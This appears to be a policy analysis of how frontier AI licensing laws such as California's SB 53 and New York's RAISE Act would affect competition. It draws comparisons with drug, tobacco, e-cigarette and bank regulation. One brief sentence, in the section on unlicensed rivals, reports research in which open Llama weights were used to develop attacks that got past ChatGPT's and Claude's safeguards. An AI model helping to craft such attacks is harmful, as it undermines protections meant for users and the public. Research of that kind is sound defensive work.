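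Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what California's SB 53 costs developers. Rinehart's figures for California, which reach $210 billion over ten years in the most extreme case, cover privacy and automated-decision rules for up to 52,326 ordinary businesses, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of a frontier AI law.

All these estimates cover reporting, documentation and a modest amount of testing, which are closer to a drug company's application than to its trials. The FDA charges $4.6 million for an application, while the lower estimate for developing a drug is $985 million. If an AI regulator required controlled experiments, such as tests of whether a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, a licence could cost far more than any of the figures above.

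Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year, about ten times the published estimates. That is 2% of revenue for a firm with $500 million and 0.02% for a firm with $50 billion. If the smaller firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it loses a fifth of that profit. The same $10 million is 10% of the cost of training a $100 million model and 0.5% of the cost of training a $2 billion one. A competitor that can raise $2 billion would not give up over $10 million, so the compliance cost is a weak barrier at the frontier. It matters more to smaller developers, if the licence covers them.

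### Who falls below the threshold

California and New York have tried to limit the burden on smaller developers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), both states' laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the computing used in later modifications, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If the $10 million licence had the same revenue threshold, a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would avoid a cost equal to a fifth of its revenue.

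New York exempts smaller developers from less than The Paypers' summary suggests. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended act, explains that frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a $1 million fine, which is 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion.

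In New York, large developers must also file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model, and pay a share of the oversight office's expenses. How the state divides those expenses will affect competition. If the office cost $10 million and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue but 0.002% for one with $50 billion. Tobacco user fees avoid this disparity because each cigarette company pays in proportion to its share of sales.

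A threshold can also discourage growth. A firm whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million would owe the whole $10 million. If it earns 20 cents on each additional dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover the cost. Some banks seem to have held back their growth to stay below $10 billion in assets. But an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would gain the extra $50 million in about seven weeks, so it has little reason to stop at $499 million, though a mature business with flat sales might.

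A computing threshold is easier to stay under than a revenue threshold, because developers can dispute what counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training computation includes a failed run that the developer restarts from a checkpoint, or the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. States could answer differently, so a model might need a licence in one state but not in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to design models to fall just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits of training. That seems likely, but nobody has measured such behaviour among AI developers.

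### Whether the market would concentrate without a licence

The effect of any barrier to entry depends on how much competition there would have been without it. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, but each further use costs very little, so the firm with the most users has the lowest average cost. Chips, data and skilled researchers are also scarce, and early leaders can secure them first.

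Vipra and Korinek see a risk that these leaders will seek rules that cement their position, because fixed compliance costs are harder for small firms to bear. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recommended the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, as a template for regulating AI. Some analysts suspected he did so because the GDPR had hurt Google's smaller competitors more than it hurt Google.

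Despite this worry, Vipra and Korinek want governments to hold the most advanced developers to strict standards, like those for public utilities, while keeping the market open to newcomers. They favour doing both because neither competition nor concentration is clearly safer. Competing firms may skimp on safety to release first, and a few firms are easier to monitor than many. But firms with monopoly profits can fund more powerful models sooner and spend more on influencing the regulator.

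Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this analysis is out of date. They write that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training a model that matches it six months later is cheap. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. They expect followers to keep up because each further gain in ability requires a disproportionate increase in computing, so the leader pays heavily for a small advantage, and because better methods steadily reduce the cost of reaching a given level. They also think user data matters less now that models improve mostly by practising on problems in virtual environments.

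Goldstein and Salib cite a report that DeepSeek trained one of its models for $294,000, but that sum covers only the final stage of training. The base model had cost several million dollars more. Even the total is a small fraction of what the leading developers spend, and the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, much of the competition that holds prices down comes from developers about half a year behind the leaders, many of whom give their models away. A licensing requirement could remove most of the competition if it covered these developers, but would hardly affect them if it applied only to the leaders.

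A fixed computing threshold would cover more followers each year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who argued against licensing in a 2023 essay on AI as Normal Technology, point out that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $2.3 million in seven years. The government could keep raising the threshold so that it covered only the newest models. But a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability when a better model comes out. Legislators who want to protect followers would therefore have to accept unlicensed models with abilities that needed a licence a few years earlier.

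### How long a review would take

The FDA aims to decide on a standard drug application about a year after a company submits it, and many e-cigarette makers have waited longer. Waits that long would be hard to carry over to AI, where a leading company may stay ahead for only about six months.

The government's reviews of AI models have been much shorter so far. The voluntary arrangement of June 2026 gives it up to 30 days with a model. Export controls that month kept two Anthropic models off the market for about 19 days, but they suspended models already in use, so this is only a rough guide to how long an approval would take.

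The main bills in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model without making every developer wait. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one such Senate draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Such a power would mostly threaten the leading developers, because they have the most capable models.

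A licence's effect on competition depends on which firms have to wait and for how long. The table assumes that a leader could release a model six months before a follower finishes an equally good one.

| Leader's wait | Follower's wait | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | None | None; the follower releases 6 months earlier |

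If every company faces the same delay, the leader's head start is unchanged. Carpenter's model of drug approval would predict the second row, since a regulator can decide sooner about a company it knows well. An AI regulator would probably do the same, because a laboratory that has already taken several models through testing has a record and staff who know what the regulator wants.

The last two rows assume a follower below the threshold. They overstate the leader's loss if the follower needs the leader's model to catch up. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, as happened with the open model Alpaca. Such developers could not start until the leader's model came out.

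Delay affects large and small firms differently from paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10%. A one-month delay would then cost a company of any size about 0.8% of its annual revenue, which is roughly $420 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue and $4.2 million for one with $500 million. If the licence also costs each company $10 million a year, the delay costs the large company about 40 times as much as the licence, but costs the small company less than half as much as the licence.

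Large firms have good reason to offer money and paperwork in exchange for faster reviews. Drug companies did this in 1992 when they agreed to pay user fees in return for review deadlines. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline for evaluating it.

A start-up waiting to release its first model is worse off than either firm in the example, because it has no older model to sell in the meantime. If it spends $20 million a month, a three-month review uses up $60 million of its investors' money. The leading firms also have large bills. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, or about $1 billion a week, and about 80% of the total is non-cancellable. But Anthropic could keep selling its current models while it waited.

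Delay would hurt the leader more if followers were exempt, but it would hurt newcomers more if everyone had to wait. A law could reduce the harm to newcomers by setting the same short deadline for deciding every application, provided the regulator had enough staff to meet it.

### Models already on the market

The tobacco law let cigarettes that were on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without review, and a Marlboro from that year can still be sold profitably today. AI models become outdated much faster. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out.

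The EU has already set a cut-off date for AI models, but it gives older models a delay rather than an exemption. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If developers replace their models within a year, many of the older ones will be out of use by then, and an exemption for existing models would be worth little to incumbents after the first year or so.

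An exemption for existing models would be worth much more if it also covered updated versions. Tobacco companies could change a cigarette without a full application by comparing it with an older one, and an AI developer might likewise claim that a heavily modified model was still the exempt one. By 2025, training after the initial stage used perhaps 10% to 20% of the computing budget for leading models, and many observers expected that share to grow. A developer with a powerful exempt model could keep improving it for some time without a license, while a newcomer would have to license its first model.

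California and New York add the computing used for each modification to the model's total, which would make this harder. New York also requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version. The FDA's experience with "substantial equivalence" suggests that companies and regulators would argue about that phrase for years.

The 1962 drug law took the opposite approach and required the FDA to review medicines it had already cleared, which took about two decades. An AI regulator that reviewed old models at a similar pace would mostly be judging products no longer in use.

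A cut-off date would affect *open-weight* models differently, because anyone can download their trained parameters. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model, so older open-weight models would in practice stay available whatever the law required. Small companies could keep building products with them, although the models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

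### Rivals without a licence

Companies that obeyed the tobacco law lost sales to importers of unauthorised e-cigarettes. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI licensing to fail in a similar way, because malicious developers would not apply. The government could monitor data centres for large training runs, but as training became cheaper, monitoring would require increasingly harsh surveillance and unusual cooperation between countries. They conceded that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, though they thought it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

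They also warned that licensing would concentrate the industry. This seems to conflict with their claim about enforcement, since a rule that anyone can ignore should not keep competitors out. But both can happen, as they did with e-cigarettes, where the FDA's requirements kept out many small companies but few importers.

How closely AI would follow this pattern depends on the kind of rival.

An American company that publishes its model's weights would be easy to find and would have to obey. A licence that required only tests before release would burden the company, but one that required it to monitor how people use the model, or to be able to withdraw it, would amount to a ban on open-weight models above the threshold.

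A foreign company that sells access over the internet would probably have to apply for a license too. New York's law already covers any frontier developer that makes its models available in the state, and a government can order app stores and payment firms to stop dealing with a company that refuses to apply. This is easier than stopping e-cigarettes hidden among other cargo at customs.

Licensing would leave foreign open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek, largely untouched unless the law also restricted their use. A government could press American websites to stop hosting the files, but copies would remain. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Duties on cloud companies would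 let a regulator see who trains large models in the United States, but not in China.

A ban on using unlicensed products would probably work better for AI than for e-cigarettes, because many of the largest buyers of AI are companies with lawyers, and they would avoid an illegal model much as a hospital avoids an unapproved drug. Without such a ban, American businesses could legally switch to a foreign model that never went through the review, which would limit how much an American leader could profit from the licence. In the earlier example based on Salop and Scheffman, the leader loses money on the rule when customers can leave easily.

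A licence that exempted foreign models might protect the leading American companies from American start-ups but do little to protect them from Chinese companies. It would also give up some safety, partly because models outside the licence could make the licensed ones less safe. Vipra and Korinek cite research in which programmers used the weights of Meta's open model Llama to develop attacks that got past the safeguards of ChatGPT and Claude.

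Narayanan and Kapoor think that relying on a single model can make AI less safe. If thousands of applications depend on one licensed model, a single vulnerability exposes all of them. If many employers use it to screen applicants, the same person may be rejected by all of them. Smokers do not face this kind of risk when most of them buy the same brand, so the tobacco case cannot be used to judge how much it matters.

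### Whether a regulator can approve a model like a drug

Daniel Carpenter, whose work on the FDA underlies much of the evidence on drug reviews, and Carson Ezell compared drug approval with AI licensing in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the applicant has carried out. They doubted that simply copying the drug system would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the possible harms, risks can spread beyond the original user, and many companies help to build and run an AI system.

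The pill a patient takes is the same as the one tested in the trial, but what an AI model can do may change a great deal after approval, because businesses connect it to other software and give it more computing time for each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that such additions increasingly determine what a system can do. A regulator that approves the model alone may therefore have tested something weaker than the system people use.

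The risk of misuse of an AI model is harder to estimate than the risk of a drug's side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that it would affect fewer than about one in 1,000 similar patients. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous questions in a developer's tests, the same conclusion about misuse would not be justified, because the people who worry the regulator will search deliberately for a request that works and so don't resemble a random sample of users.

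The lack of an exact standard for proving a model safe may hurt smaller rivals more than the cost of the tests. It leaves much to the regulator's judgement, as happened with flavoured e-cigarettes, and a large laboratory can afford to argue its case for longer.

Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval regulation. They thought governments could learn from lighter kinds of AI regulation first and that better tests would solve some of the problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), which draws on their work, is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of an approval regime for frontier AI, but lists steps that governments should take before applying one. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have a stated medical purpose that the agency can test them against, whereas the buyers of a general-purpose model decide what to use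 it for.

### Features with no close equivalent in AI

Patents and exclusivity periods protect a newly approved drug from copies. The AI proposals offer nothing similar, so a developer that pays for a licence may face competition from an equally good model six months later. Later developers would also lack the cheaper approval route that makers of generic drugs have, because their models are not copies of the leader's, and the leader's safety tests are little evidence of how safe those models are. The closest equivalent to a generic drug would be a slightly modified version of a model that already has a licence.

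Health groups welcomed lower cigarette sales, whereas most supporters of AI licensing want people to have useful models. Drug approval is therefore a better comparison than tobacco. Patients suffer when a useful drug arrives late, and a model that a regulator keeps off the market might have helped patients, students or small businesses. Vipra and Korinek allow that lower output could be beneficial if models cause enough harm to people other than their users, but this makes AI more like tobacco only for someone who already believes the harm is large.

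Bank thresholds depend on assets, which banks report regularly under common accounting rules and which roughly indicate how much damage a failure could do. Revenue is just as easy to measure, but a laboratory could raise several billion dollars and train a highly capable model before selling anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a threshold based on spending on AI research, would cover that laboratory.

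No measure of company size solves the remaining problem, which is that a dangerous model from a company with $50 million in revenue could do as much harm as the same model from Google. The failure of a bank with $100 million in assets, by contrast, mostly hurts its owners and the deposit insurance fund. Exempting small AI developers might therefore give up a lot of protection if cheap models become dangerous, whereas exempting small banks gave up little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing especially insufficient if it applies only to the largest efforts, as Altman proposed in 2023.

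### The features side by side

| Feature | Clearest case | Would it hold for a frontier AI licence? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance weighs more on small firms | Banks, e-cigarettes | Yes, but the cost is small next to a frontier training budget | Moderate; the best estimate is for a draft EU law |
| Size thresholds protect small firms | Banks | Yes, if based on revenue or research spending | Good; California and New York already use a revenue threshold |
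| Thresholds discourage growth | Banks | Probably little for fast-growing firms, more where computing sets the line | Weak; nobody has measured it in AI |
| Review delays release | Drugs, e-cigarettes | Yes, and a drug-length review would outlast the leader's head start | Moderate; the head start is an estimate |
| Regulators decide faster on familiar firms | Drugs | Probably | Good for drugs, untested for AI |
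| Existing products escape review | Tobacco | Briefly, unless the exemption covers updated versions | Moderate; models age quickly |
| Rivals sell without permission | E-cigarettes | Yes, mainly through foreign open-weight models | Moderate; it depends on whether using them stays legal |
| Approval brings protection from copies | Drugs | No | Good; the current proposals contain no such protection |
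| Lower sales are a public gain | Tobacco | No, unless the models do great harm to others | Disputed |
| Size indicates potential harm | Banks | Only partly, because small developers can build capable models | Moderate |
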